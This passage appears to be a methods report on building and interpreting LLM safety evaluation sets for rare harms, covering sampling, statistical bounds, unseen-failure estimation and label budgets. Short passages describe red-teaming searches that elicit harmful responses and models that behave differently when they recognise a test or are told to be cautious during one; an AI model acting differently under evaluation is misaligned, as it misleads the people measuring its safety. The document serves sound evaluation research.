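Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty tried to improve on these odds with diversity sampling in *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (March 2026). Their method generates the first 64 tokens of 1,024 responses to the same prompt. It keeps and extends 256 of these, then keeps and extends 64, and finishes 16. At each stage it looks for a set of responses that are far apart in embedding space and fairly probable under the model. The idea is that most responses are similar refusals, so a varied set should include something else.

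The team tested four open models from the Llama 2 and Qwen families on 100 prompts from each of four benchmarks. With 16 finished responses per prompt, the method found a harmful one for 83% of prompts on average, compared with 45% for 16 random responses. With 64 responses, the averages rose to 96% and 70%.

The comparison is fair if the main cost is having people read the responses, but less fair if it is computing. The 16-response version generates up to about 94,000 tokens per prompt, including the discarded beginnings, which is enough for 184 complete random responses of the same maximum length.

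Hajra and colleagues also measured how varied the harmful responses were. The diverse method usually scored higher than random sampling, but the measures sometimes disagreed. For one Qwen model on one benchmark, the diverse method had a higher average embedding distance (0.45 compared with 0.30), but random sampling had a larger share of distinct word pairs (0.64 compared with 0.58). Hajra and colleagues trust the embedding measures more, because different words can express the same meaning. But the diverse method selects responses by embedding distance, which partly guarantees a high score on a similar measure. Having people sort the responses by type of failure would be a more independent check.

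All the prompts in these tests were openly harmful requests, for which a refusal and a harmful answer look very different. Failures on ordinary prompts can be much harder to separate from safe answers. If someone asks about a common medicine, an answer with a dangerous dose may have nearly the same embedding as an answer with the right dose. The dose may also come after the first 64 tokens, by which point the method has already discarded three-quarters of the responses.

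## What do results on a selected set show about a model?

A set built to cover rare harms contains far more of them than users send, so a model's failure rate on the set isn't the rate at which it will fail in deployment. Suppose one rare category makes up 0.1% of a chatbot's traffic, and the model fails on 20% of those prompts and on 1% of all others. A team tests it on 1,000 prompts, half from the rare category and half from the rest. It should see about 100 failures in the first half and five in the second, or 10.5% overall. In traffic, the failure rate is

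0.001 × 20% + 0.999 × 1% = 1.02%

which is about a tenth of the raw figure.

The raw figure can also rank two models in the wrong order. In this made-up comparison, Model B does better on the rare category and worse on everything else.

| | Rare category | Everything else | Raw rate on the half-and-half set | Rate in traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 1% | 10.5% | 1.02% |
| Model B | 10% | 2% | 6% | 2.01% |

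Model B has the lower failure rate on the set but fails about twice as often in traffic. It might still be the better model if failures in the rare category are much more serious. Readers can't tell from either overall rate, so they need the rate for each category.

Even after the correction, the half-and-half set measures the overall rate less precisely than 1,000 random prompts would. Its standard error is 0.44 percentage points rather than 0.32, because the 500 rare prompts hardly affect the weighted figure and its precision comes almost entirely from the other 500. The set is much better for measuring the failure rate in the rare category. It estimates that 20% rate with a standard error of 1.8 points, whereas 1,000 random prompts would contain about one prompt from the category.

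### Knowing each prompt's chance of selection

The correction works because the team knows how heavily it oversampled the rare category. The result for each prompt x gets a weight of p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of drawing that prompt from traffic and q(x) is the probability of drawing it for the evaluation set. In the example, each rare prompt gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and each other prompt gets 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. Adding the weights of the failed prompts and dividing by 1,000 gives 1.02% again.

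Inverse-probability weighting can't estimate a model's failure rate on the full pool of prompts from a deterministic selection. Greedy k-centre with a fixed starting prompt returns the same selection every time, so each prompt's inclusion probability is either 1 or 0. The model could fail on every unselected prompt and the result wouldn't change.

A team might try to correct this by counting each selected prompt's result for the pool prompts nearest to it, but this relies on the model treating neighbouring prompts alike, which it often doesn't do with a harmful prompt and its harmless twin. In the earlier toy pool with the rare prompts at 10.3, the first three picks were the prompts at 0, 40 and 11. The result for the prompt at 11 would count for 39 prompts, including both rare ones. If the model failed only on the rare prompts, the estimated failure rate would be 0%, while the true rate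 in the pool would be 2%.

A team that draws prompts at random, such as a fixed number from each cluster, knows each prompt's probability of being included.

Importance sampling is a more flexible version of the same idea. The team can give every prompt a different chance of selection, for example based on a harm classifier's score, as long as it records those chances. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, developed a form of it for test data with extreme class imbalance. Their method draws a batch, gets labels for it, updates the selection probabilities, and repeats. The estimate after N draws is

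(1/N) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] ℓ(x, y)

where ℓ measures the error on one example. They used it to evaluate classifiers, but it works equally well for a chatbot if ℓ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a safe one.

Their analysis also shows why random sampling is so inefficient here. Measuring a rate G with standard error w, within a category that makes up a share ε of the data, takes about G(1 − G)/(w²ε) randomly sampled labels. For a 20% failure rate, a standard error of five percentage points and self-harm's share of 0.04%, that is 160,000 prompts, of which only 64 would concern self-harm.

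Marchant and Rubinstein compared the methods on seven datasets, repeating each test 1,000 times. One dataset, for matching records from two sources, had 1,075 non-matches for every match. On that dataset, random sampling and sampling from groups in proportion to their size both had at least ten times the mean squared error of the methods that favoured likely matches. This is a concern for teams that use proportional quotas. After 2,000 labels, their method was the best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets. Random sampling was competitive when the imbalance was mild.

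The estimate is only reliable if every prompt on which the model might fail has some chance of selection. Very small chances also make it less reliable. Suppose a classifier rates prompts that hint at self-harm as almost certainly harmless, and the team samples by its scores. Such a prompt might have a thousandth of the chance it would have under ordinary random sampling. If it is selected, it gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the result. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing some ordinary random sampling into the selection so that the labels can be used for other measurements too. This also limits the weights, since none can exceed 10 if a tenth of the draws are random.

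### What zero failures can rule out

Even when the sampling is sound, small categories support only weak claims. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent prompts all get safe responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 50 prompts with no failures, the bound is 5.8%. The two-sided interval mentioned earlier reaches about 7% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on this side. For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n, by the same approximation that gives the 3/p draws needed to find a rare prompt.

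| Independent prompts, all with safe responses | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Pooling categories lowers the upper bound on the failure rate without making the model safer in any single category. If a model handled all 440 SORRY-Bench prompts safely, the bound on its average failure rate would be 0.7%, but the bound for any one of the 44 categories would be 25.9%. To be 95% sure about all 44 categories at once, a team would have to allow for failure rates of up to 49%.

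All these bounds apply only to the distribution that the prompts came from. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that without an assumption connecting the test distribution to deployment, a test with no failures places no limit on failures in deployment. The model might fail on a kind of prompt that is nearly absent from the test but makes up most of the traffic. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.19 to each other and only about 0.06 to the real queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary use, though, and Kaur says the benchmarks might be much closer to real attacks, for which she knew of no large public collection.

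If the inclusion probabilities are known, results on the selected set can be used to bound the failure rate in traffic. If no prompt in the set has a weight above W, the failure rate in traffic can't be more than W times the rate under the set's own distribution. The largest weight in the half-and-half example is about 2. If 1,000 random draws from that mixture produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.3% for the mixture and about 0.6% for traffic.

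### Fifty paraphrases are not fifty prompts

The formula also assumes that the prompts are independent, and many sets break this assumption by including several versions of the same request. A model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too, so they add little information. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Take 50 prompts made up of ten requests with five paraphrases each, and a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 4.2, so the 50 prompts are worth about 12 independent ones. With 12 clean results the upper bound is 22% instead of 5.8%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is only an approximation. A beta-binomial model, which represents the correlation directly, gives about 19%.

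Diversity sampling helps when it makes the model's failures less correlated. If the team replaced the paraphrases with different situations and the correlation fell to 0.1, the 50 prompts would count as about 36 independent ones, and the bound would be 8%. Dissimilar embeddings don't guarantee a lower correlation, since two prompts can be far apart in wording and subject and still get the same refusal for the same reason. Variety also doesn't make up for non-random selection, because 50 very different prompts picked by hand aren't a sample from any distribution.

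Several responses to one prompt are correlated in the same way. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those were harmful. It did report that about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were problematic. Readers can't calculate the share of harmful responses, which is closer to what users experience, from the published numbers.

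### The evidential ceiling

Kaur's main question is how much a clean result should change anyone's mind. She compares two hypotheses. Under H₁ the model's failure rate is p, which is too high. Under H₀ it is rp, which is acceptable, with r = 0.5 if the developer claims to have halved the rate. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result under H₁ divided by its probability under H₀. For n independent prompts and no failures it is

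Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

and multiplying the earlier odds of H₁ by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, Λ₀ is 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now put the probability of the dangerous one at 44%, so the test has barely moved them.

When p is small, ln Λ₀ is approximately −np(1 − r). To push the odds down to a fraction τ of what they were, a test therefore needs about

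n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)]

prompts. If the largest affordable test has N prompts, putting N in place of n and solving for p gives the lowest failure rate at which a clean result can be that convincing:

p_min = −ln τ / [N(1 − r)]

The evidential ceiling is the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds that a model is unsafe, for a given budget. With 100,000 prompts and r = 0.5, a clean result can't halve those odds if p is below about 0.0014%. How far the odds should shift depends on the stakes. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

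Kaur states that the limit holds for a test "whatever its prompt diversity". More diverse prompts can be more independent, but her formula already assumes full independence, so diversity alone can't raise the limit.

However, choosing different prompts can change p itself. In the first example, failures in the rare category make up 0.02% of all traffic. Suppose a team wants to know whether the model fails on 20% of prompts in that category or on 10%. If the team sees no failures, it would need about 23,000 prompts from random traffic to cut the odds of the 20% rate against the 10% rate tenfold, but only 20 prompts from the rare category. Finding those 20 by random sampling would take about 20,000 prompts, so the saving depends on having a more efficient way to find them.

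Kaur makes a related point about red-teaming. She replaces the two failure rates with q₁ and q₀, the chances that a testing procedure produces a harmful response from an unsafe model and from an acceptable one. A clean trial then provides

κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds. An attack campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 provides 3.17 bits if it fails, which cuts the odds ninefold. If both chances are 0.9, it provides none, because the campaign usually succeeds against acceptable models too. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a red-teaming set informative. The prompts also have to separate safe models from unsafe ones.

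These numbers are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements. Measuring q₁ requires a model already known to be unsafe, and the measured value will be too high if the model under test recognises the test and behaves better than usual. When an expert adapts each prompt to the previous response, the whole campaign is one trial, and counting each prompt as a separate trial would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

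Kaur then examined eight evaluation suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts. The table shows, for three of the sizes she considered, how likely a model with a given true failure rate is to pass without a failure.

| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% |

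Seven of the eight suites would each pass a model with a true failure rate of 1% less than 5% of the time. Keeping that chance below 5% for a model with a 0.1% failure rate takes about 3,000 prompts, more than any of the suites has. Comparing two models takes more prompts than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. A tester would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had halved a 1% failure rate. With the eight suites, the chance of detecting this ranged from 15% to 59%.

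Kaur took only the size of each suite from the suite itself and assumed the failure rates. She also put very different tests on one scale, including XSTest, which measures excessive refusal, and SafetyBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions. Her audit is therefore better evidence about what sets of these sizes can show than about the quality of any one suite.

Kaur writes in the abstract that, at higher failure rates, a clean result outweighs a single reproduced failure. At p = 1% with 520 prompts, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. But the dangerous hypothesis predicts about five failures in that test, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer hypothesis, as Kaur explains later. The finding therefore doesn't mean that a clean test can cancel out a failure someone has already found.

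The paper is a single-author preprint. Kaur says its mathematics is elementary and follows from a result published in 1983. The formulas are therefore easy to check, but the conclusions for any real harm depend on failure rates that few developers publish.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen yet

Testers can calculate these bounds only for failures that they know to look for. Good–Turing estimation offers a way to judge how much is still missing. Suppose a team collects a random sample of n failures and sorts them into types. If f₁ types appear exactly once, the estimated probability that the next failure belongs to a new type is

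f₁/n

To see why, suppose we remove one failure at random. If its type appears nowhere else in the sample, that failure would have been a new discovery, and the chance of picking such a failure is f₁/n. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024) describes the small bias that comes from estimating the chance for a sample of n − 1 and applying it to n. It also reports estimators with about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error.

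If 12 of 200 failures are each the only one of their type, an estimated 6% of failures belong to types missing from the sample. That 6% could be one missing type or 60 types that each account for 0.1% of failures. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the missing types are.

The error can be large too. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that, with probability 1 − γ, the estimate is within

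1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/n)

of the true value. At 95% confidence and n = 200, that is 36 percentage points, so the guarantee says only that the true value is somewhere between 0% and 42%. With 10,000 failures the margin is about 5 points. The guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution, so the typical error should be smaller, but a missing share of 0.1% is far below what it can detect.

The formula also needs a random sample, because it relies on how often types repeat, and diversity sampling is designed to avoid repeats. If there are exactly 50 types of failure and a diverse selection includes one of each, every type appears once and the estimate is 100%, even though no type is missing. A red-teaming generator that keeps reusing a few framings would cause the opposite error. Almost every type it found would appear more than once, so the estimate would be close to zero no matter how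 many framings it had never tried.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend the idea to types that are present but scarce. Their measure is the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples:

B(τ) = Σₓ P(x) · 1[N(x) < τ]

where P(x) is the probability of type x and N(x) is the number of examples of it. With τ = 1 it covers only unseen types, while with τ = 50 it would include every harm with too few examples for even a rough failure rate. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each type by its severity, which would suit a team worried about rare but serious harms.

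The measure was tested on data from wearable sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on language models. In both cases, about 95% of the probability belonged to types with fewer than five examples. But these results use observed frequencies in place of the true probabilities, and an unseen type has an observed frequency of zero. This makes B(1), the total probability of unseen types, always zero, so the 95% figures leave out the types that Good–Turing estimation is meant to account for.

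The blind-spot mass also depends on how the data is divided into types. It went up when Pal and colleagues divided one set of sensor data into 44 or 78 types instead of 14. A harm taxonomy has the same effect. A team that records every self-harm failure under one heading could find no types that appear only once, but it might find several if it separates eating disorders, hints and late signs of risk in long conversations.

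*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies this kind of estimate to AI testing. It gives an upper bound on the probability that a session will contain an unseen type of failure. The bound is valid at every point during testing, so testers can check it after each session and stop when it is low enough. In one version, a language model groups failures that call for the same remedy. In another, a failure counts as new if the embedding of its description isn't close to that of any earlier failure. The paper reports that the bound remained valid in both versions, but what counts as unseen depends on the chosen rule. If two different harms have similar embeddings, the second one won't count as new.

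### Short tests and the prompts they drop

Some researchers want smaller evaluation sets that give the same scores. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a method from educational testing to eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory assumes that the chance of a safe response depends on the model's ability θ and two properties of the prompt, its difficulty b and its discrimination a:

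P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A prompt's discrimination, a, measures how sharply it separates models with ability above its difficulty level from those below it. The information that the prompt provides about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of responding safely. This is greatest when P is 50%. At 99%, the prompt provides about 1/25 as much information.

The team used this to pick prompts one at a time, updating its estimate of the model's ability after each response. About ten prompts chosen this way were enough to estimate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and a test of excessive refusal, with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

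Filtering a collection before selecting from it can remove prompts that matter for rare harms. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first removed every prompt on which all the models got the same result, along with some that had no usable answers, reducing the collection from 5,255 prompts to 5,067. Removing prompts with identical results makes sense for comparing models, because those prompts don't show any difference between them. But one of the 188 removed prompts might be one that every model fails, which is a serious finding. Another might test a rare harm that every model has handled safely so far but the next model might not.

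A prompt that only one or two models failed would stay in the collection, but a short test would probably leave it out because it would usually provide little information. Pruning by similarity can also lose rare prompts, though for a different reason. Ten prompts from SORRY-Bench can cover at most ten of its 44 categories, but they can still predict the total score because models that refuse one kind of harmful request tend to refuse others. If a new model had an unusual weakness in one of the missing categories, the short test would not detect it.

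Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that reproducing a benchmark's score with a short test doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. They also found that a single score can't summarise the eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on the test of excessive refusal, so averaging the two scores hides both results.

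The study also tested a person-fit statistic, which may be more useful for rare harms. It measures whether a model's pattern of results is plausible for its overall ability. A model that fails easy prompts and passes hard ones gets an unusual value even if its total score looks normal. The team used the statistic to find models that had been instructed to be extra cautious during a test. When the caution applied only to some prompts, the statistic detected at least 80% of these cases, with 10% false alarms. In principle, it could also flag a model with one odd weakness, but only if the test still includes the easy prompts that the model fails.

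### Forecasting failures from near misses

A team that already knows which behaviour it is worried about can learn something from a test with no failures. Jones and colleagues use each query's elicitation probability to measure how close it came to producing the behaviour. They then estimate how high that probability will be for the worst query in a much larger deployment.

Extreme-value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample, suggests that if p is the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries, −log(−log p) should rise in a straight line as log n increases. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest values in the evaluation set and extend it to larger n. Along the line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has 0.1%, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which means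 it is multiplied by 0.75. Applying that factor twice more gives 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst of 100,000.

The researchers tested this method on Claude models from 2024, using generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. With evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

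Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual queries can change the forecast considerably. For most of the tests, the team measured the chance of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, it sampled at least 100 responses to each query and checked them for useful instructions. In 75% of cases in that test, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

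The forecast also assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but diversity-based sampling deliberately changes the evaluation distribution. In the half-and-half example, 1,000 prompts include 500 from the rare category, as many as 500,000 prompts from ordinary traffic would contain. If the riskiest prompts all belong to that category, the worst prompt in the set is roughly as risky as the worst of 500,000 ordinary prompts. Someone who plots it as the worst of 1,000 will forecast far too much risk. A team could in principle correct the plot using known selection probabilities, but it couldn't tell where the points belong if it had selected the prompts deterministically.

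## How can a team build such a set on a limited budget?

A team with a fixed number of labels has to decide how many prompts each harm category gets. Several published sets give every category the same number, for somewhat different reasons.

### Equal numbers per category

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has ten prompts for each of 44 categories. To build it, the team gathered 3,656 prompts from ten older datasets and had GPT-4 sort them. Fraud had about three times as many prompts as self-harm, although a failure on self-harm can be just as serious. After the team removed poor prompts and duplicates, many categories had too few left. Nine collectors, each responsible for about five categories, reused or rewrote older prompts where they could and wrote new ones otherwise. Only 26 of the final 440 prompts are identical to an older one.

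Giving each category the same number of prompts is also a judgement about how much each category matters. SORRY-Bench has ten prompts about terrorism and ten about promoting a religion, and both sets count equally toward its overall score.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger set from MLCommons, with 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazards in a practice version and another 1,000 for each in a confidential version used for grading. Each hazard needs many prompts because it gets its own grade. Even 1,000 are too few to confirm the top grade, which allows at most 0.1% harmful responses. If all 1,000 responses are safe, the 95% upper bound on the harmful response rate is 0.3%.

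A team can balance a set across categories while deliberately weighting it toward severe harms. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) presents 1,100 prompts about medical misuse, with 110 in each of ten categories. It rates 451 of them as critical, 450 as high risk, 162 as medium and 37 as low. This suits a test of severe harms, but it leaves an average of fewer than four low-risk prompts per category, too few to show how a model handles milder requests.

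Setting a quota for every combination of categories from several lists soon requires more examples than a limited budget can cover. *ATBench* (2026), which tests AI agents, controls its coverage with eight sources of risk, 14 ways of failing and ten kinds of harm. These lists have 1,120 combinations, so 50 examples of each would mean 56,000 examples in total.

A set with equal quotas also doesn't show how often each harm comes up in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses the share of each harm in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, where self-harm makes up 0.05% and sexual content 5.93%. If a model failed on 1% of each, a million messages with that mix would produce five failures on self-harm and 593 on sexual content. A team therefore needs a random sample of conversations as well as its quotas.

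### One step of the category-entropy rule

Instead of quotas, Zhu and colleagues use the diversity score mentioned earlier. Their January 2026 pipeline adds one item at a time, and the score for a candidate x and a selected set S is

½ [ (H(S with x) − H(S)) / ln K + d(x, S) ]

where K is the number of categories, d is the distance from x to the nearest selected item, and H is the category entropy, −Σ p_c ln p_c, which is highest when all categories have equal shares.

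Suppose there are six categories and the set has four items so far, three about privacy and one about toxicity. The set's entropy is 0.562. Adding a first item about health risks would raise the entropy to 0.950, and dividing the gain by ln 6 gives 0.217. If the item is 0.20 from its nearest neighbour, its diversity score is (0.217 + 0.20)/2 = 0.208. The table compares it with two other made-up candidates.

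| Candidate | Entropy gain | Distance | Diversity score | Models that fail on it | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth privacy item | −0.035 | 0.40 | 0.183 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Second toxicity item | 0.062 | 0.30 | 0.181 | 20% | 0.46 |
| First health item | 0.217 | 0.20 | 0.208 | 10% | 0.31 |

The health item has the best diversity score, but the pipeline would pick another privacy item because diversity counts for only 20% of the total. Another 50% depends on how evenly a group of test models splits between safe and harmful responses, and 30% on how harmful the responses are. The table uses the share of models that fail as a stand-in for harmfulness. An item from a new category is therefore passed over if most models already handle it well.

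The rule seems to add little variety in Zhu and colleagues' own test. When they removed the whole selection step, their measure of diversity fell only from 83.10 to 82.76, while the average spread in models' results fell from 15.03 to 5.18. They call the selected set a global optimum, but picking the best item at each step doesn't guarantee one when an item's score depends on earlier picks. A team with fixed quotas can still use a score like this to choose items within each category.

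### Dividing 6,000 labels

Suppose a team can afford 6,000 labels and wants 60 prompts from a category that makes up 0.03% of traffic. Labelling a random sample would find about two. If active learning raised the category's share of the labelled prompts to 0.67%, as OpenAI's did for threatening hate, the team would find about 40, and experts or a generator would have to supply the other 20.

The team shouldn't spend every label on that search, however. One possible division is

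| Part of the set | Labels | Expected examples of the rare category | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of traffic | 1,000 | Fewer than 1 | Estimating failure rates |
| Search using seeds and classifier scores | 4,500 | About 40 | Filling quotas |
| Random picks from many clusters | 500 | Probably fewer than 1 | Finding harms nobody listed |
| Prompts from experts | None from this budget | 20 | Filling gaps the search leaves |

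Forty examples of threatening hate is a reasonable estimate for 4,500 labels, but the team can't rely on it. OpenAI's 0.67% was the average for a mixture that included random samples, and Markov and colleagues don't say how many. The 4,500 labels would yield about 30 examples if hardly any of the mixture was random, or 45 if a third was, because the rest would then have contained about 1% threatening hate. Even if the true average were 40, the count could vary by chance from about 28 to 53. The team should therefore search first and commission the written prompts once it knows how many it needs.

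The pool must also be large enough. If a harm appears in 0.03% of prompts, a pool needs at least about 133,000 prompts to contain 40 examples. If the search misses most of the examples, the pool must be several times larger.

Common categories can use up the labeling budget. OpenAI's 6,000 selections included about 1,530 texts with sexual content. A team can limit this by no longer selecting for a category once its quota is full. In OpenAI's case, a quota of 60 would have saved up to about 1,470 labels, enough to find about ten more examples of threatening hate. The real saving would have been smaller because some texts belong to several categories.

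A search also needs seed examples. When Markov and colleagues had no public data on self-harm, they started with human-labelled text that GPT-3 had generated from templates. A team should replace synthetic seeds like these with real examples as soon as the search finds some.

The cluster part is small because clustering has rarely beaten random sampling at finding rare examples. Its labellers need an "other" option for prompts that look harmful but fit no category. Xie and colleagues used this option when building their taxonomy. Four of them read every prompt that GPT-4 had put under "Others" and decided whether to add or split a category, repeating the process until they agreed that no more changes were needed. They could find only harms present in the ten older datasets, whereas a team that clusters new traffic might find others.

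Experts are most useful for the prompts that a search is likely to miss. For AILuminate, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. MLCommons wanted these prompts because its main suppliers had relied on machine translation and a lay understanding of the culture.

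For every prompt, the team should record which route found it, its chance of selection if known, the date, and any seeds or classifier version used. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), a plan for maintaining AILuminate, also includes who wrote each prompt, by what method, and why it is in the set. If a model fails on four of the 40 prompts from the search and ten of the 20 from experts, the separate failure rates of 10% and 50% are more informative than the combined rate of 23%.

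### Removing near-copies

Some of the 40 prompts may be near-copies of each other, so the team should remove these before it counts how many more it needs. If it removes 12, experts have to write 32 prompts instead of 20.

A simple check is Jaccard similarity, which compares the sets of words A and B in two prompts:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Xie and colleagues compared each of their 440 prompts with its closest match in the older datasets, dividing the number of words the two prompts shared by the number of distinct words across both. Two prompts that each have ten distinct words and share eight of them would score 8/12, or 67%. The average score was 44.5%, and 75 of the 440 prompts scored above 80%.

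When a team looks for duplicate prompts, word overlap misses paraphrases, and an embedding may place a harmful prompt close to a harmless one that resembles it. The team should therefore label the prompts first and compare them only within a category, so that it doesn't delete one of these prompts as a copy of the other. A person can check the closest pairs. Forty prompts make 780 pairs, but only a few dozen are likely to be close enough to need reading.

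Copies in the random sample should stay. They show how often people send such messages, and removing them would distort the failure rate.

### Auditing the search with a second one

A second search of the same pool can show how much the first one missed. Suppose the first search found 40 distinct prompts from the rare category. The second finds 15, and ten of them are among the first 40. If the second search is no more likely to find a prompt that the first one found, this suggests that the first found about two-thirds of all the examples. The estimated total is

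N = n₁n₂ / m = 40 × 15 / 10 = 60

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each search found and m is the overlap. Together the searches have found 45, so about 15 remain in the pool.

The method is called capture–recapture. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch and counting the marked ones in a second catch. Software engineers use it to estimate how many defects their inspections missed, and *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a review of ten years of that research.

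With so few prompts, the estimate has a standard error of about eight, so the true total could plausibly be from 45 to 75, even if the two searches are independent.

Searches for harmful prompts are rarely independent, because almost any method can easily find explicit prompts. The following made-up pool would produce the same counts.

| | In the pool | First search | Second search | Found by both |
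|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts | 50 | 38 | 13 | 10 |
| Hints | 70 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 120 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

The formula still gives 60, half the true total. Its estimate of 49 for the explicit prompts is nearly right, but it misses almost all the hints. Both searches concentrate on the same prompts, so they overlap heavily, which makes the estimate too low. If instead the first search covers mostly English and the second mostly Hindi, they will hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high.

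The team can check the estimate against the number of examples expected in a pool of that size. If a category's share is 0.03%, a pool of 500,000 prompts should contain about 150 examples, so an estimate of 60 would suggest that both searches miss the same kinds of examples. This check requires a reliable figure for the share, which labeling 1,000 random prompts can't provide.

The second search will be more independent if the team changes both the people and the tools. Two classifiers won't differ much if their training data came from the same place, and Röttger and colleagues found that most of the 2024 datasets they reviewed reused older data. If the first search used a classifier, someone who knows the subject could run the second using phrases and written descriptions, without seeing the earlier results.

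At a rate of 0.67%, finding 15 examples takes about 2,200 labels, more than a third of the original budget. The team can reuse its labels for prompts that both searches select, but it may still have enough budget to audit only its most serious categories. In this example, the audit adds five new prompts, which leaves 15 for the experts to write, preferably of kinds that neither search found.

### When to stop searching

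The simplest rule is to stop when the quota is full, but 60 prompts of one kind fill a quota as well as 60 of many kinds. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance that the next find will be of a new type. For deciding how much more to label, a team needs a forecast over a larger batch. *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014) studies the chance of a new type after a given number of further draws, and *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) discusses a 1956 formula by Good and Toulmin for the number of new types. If Φᵢ types have appeared exactly i times, and the next sample is t times as large as the first, the expected number of new types is

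Φ₁t − Φ₂t² + Φ₃t³ − …

The 2015 paper illustrates this with the naturalist Corbet, who trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on. With t = 1, alternately adding and subtracting these counts predicts 75 new species from another two years of trapping.

Suppose the 40 finds from the first search fall into 14 types. Six types appear once, four appear twice, two appear three times, and the two most common appear nine and 11 times. For another 20 finds, t is 0.5 and the formula predicts about two new types. At a find rate of 0.67%, this would take about 3,000 labels, or roughly 1,300 for each new type. If an expert can think of a new situation and write it up for less than those 1,300 labels cost, the team should stop searching.

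Longer forecasts are much less stable. For another 40 finds, the formula predicts six new types, but it would predict only two if the two most common types had appeared ten times each. The calculation also assumes the next sample comes from the same distribution. Retraining the classifier between rounds changes the distribution, so the forecast is a rough guide for a targeted search and works best for the random sample.

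### Labels that need a specialist or permission

Ordinary annotators can miss problems that a clinician would see. For AILuminate, MLCommons brought in a mental-health laboratory at Stanford to review responses about suicide and self-harm. The laboratory also developed a way to grade prompts by the level of suicidal thinking they show. Ghosh and colleagues call this work exploratory and say a future version of the benchmark may use it.

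Specialists' time is expensive, so general labellers can do the first pass. Specialists should also read a random sample of perhaps 200 rejected prompts, weighted towards those the search ranked highly, to catch hints that the labellers missed.

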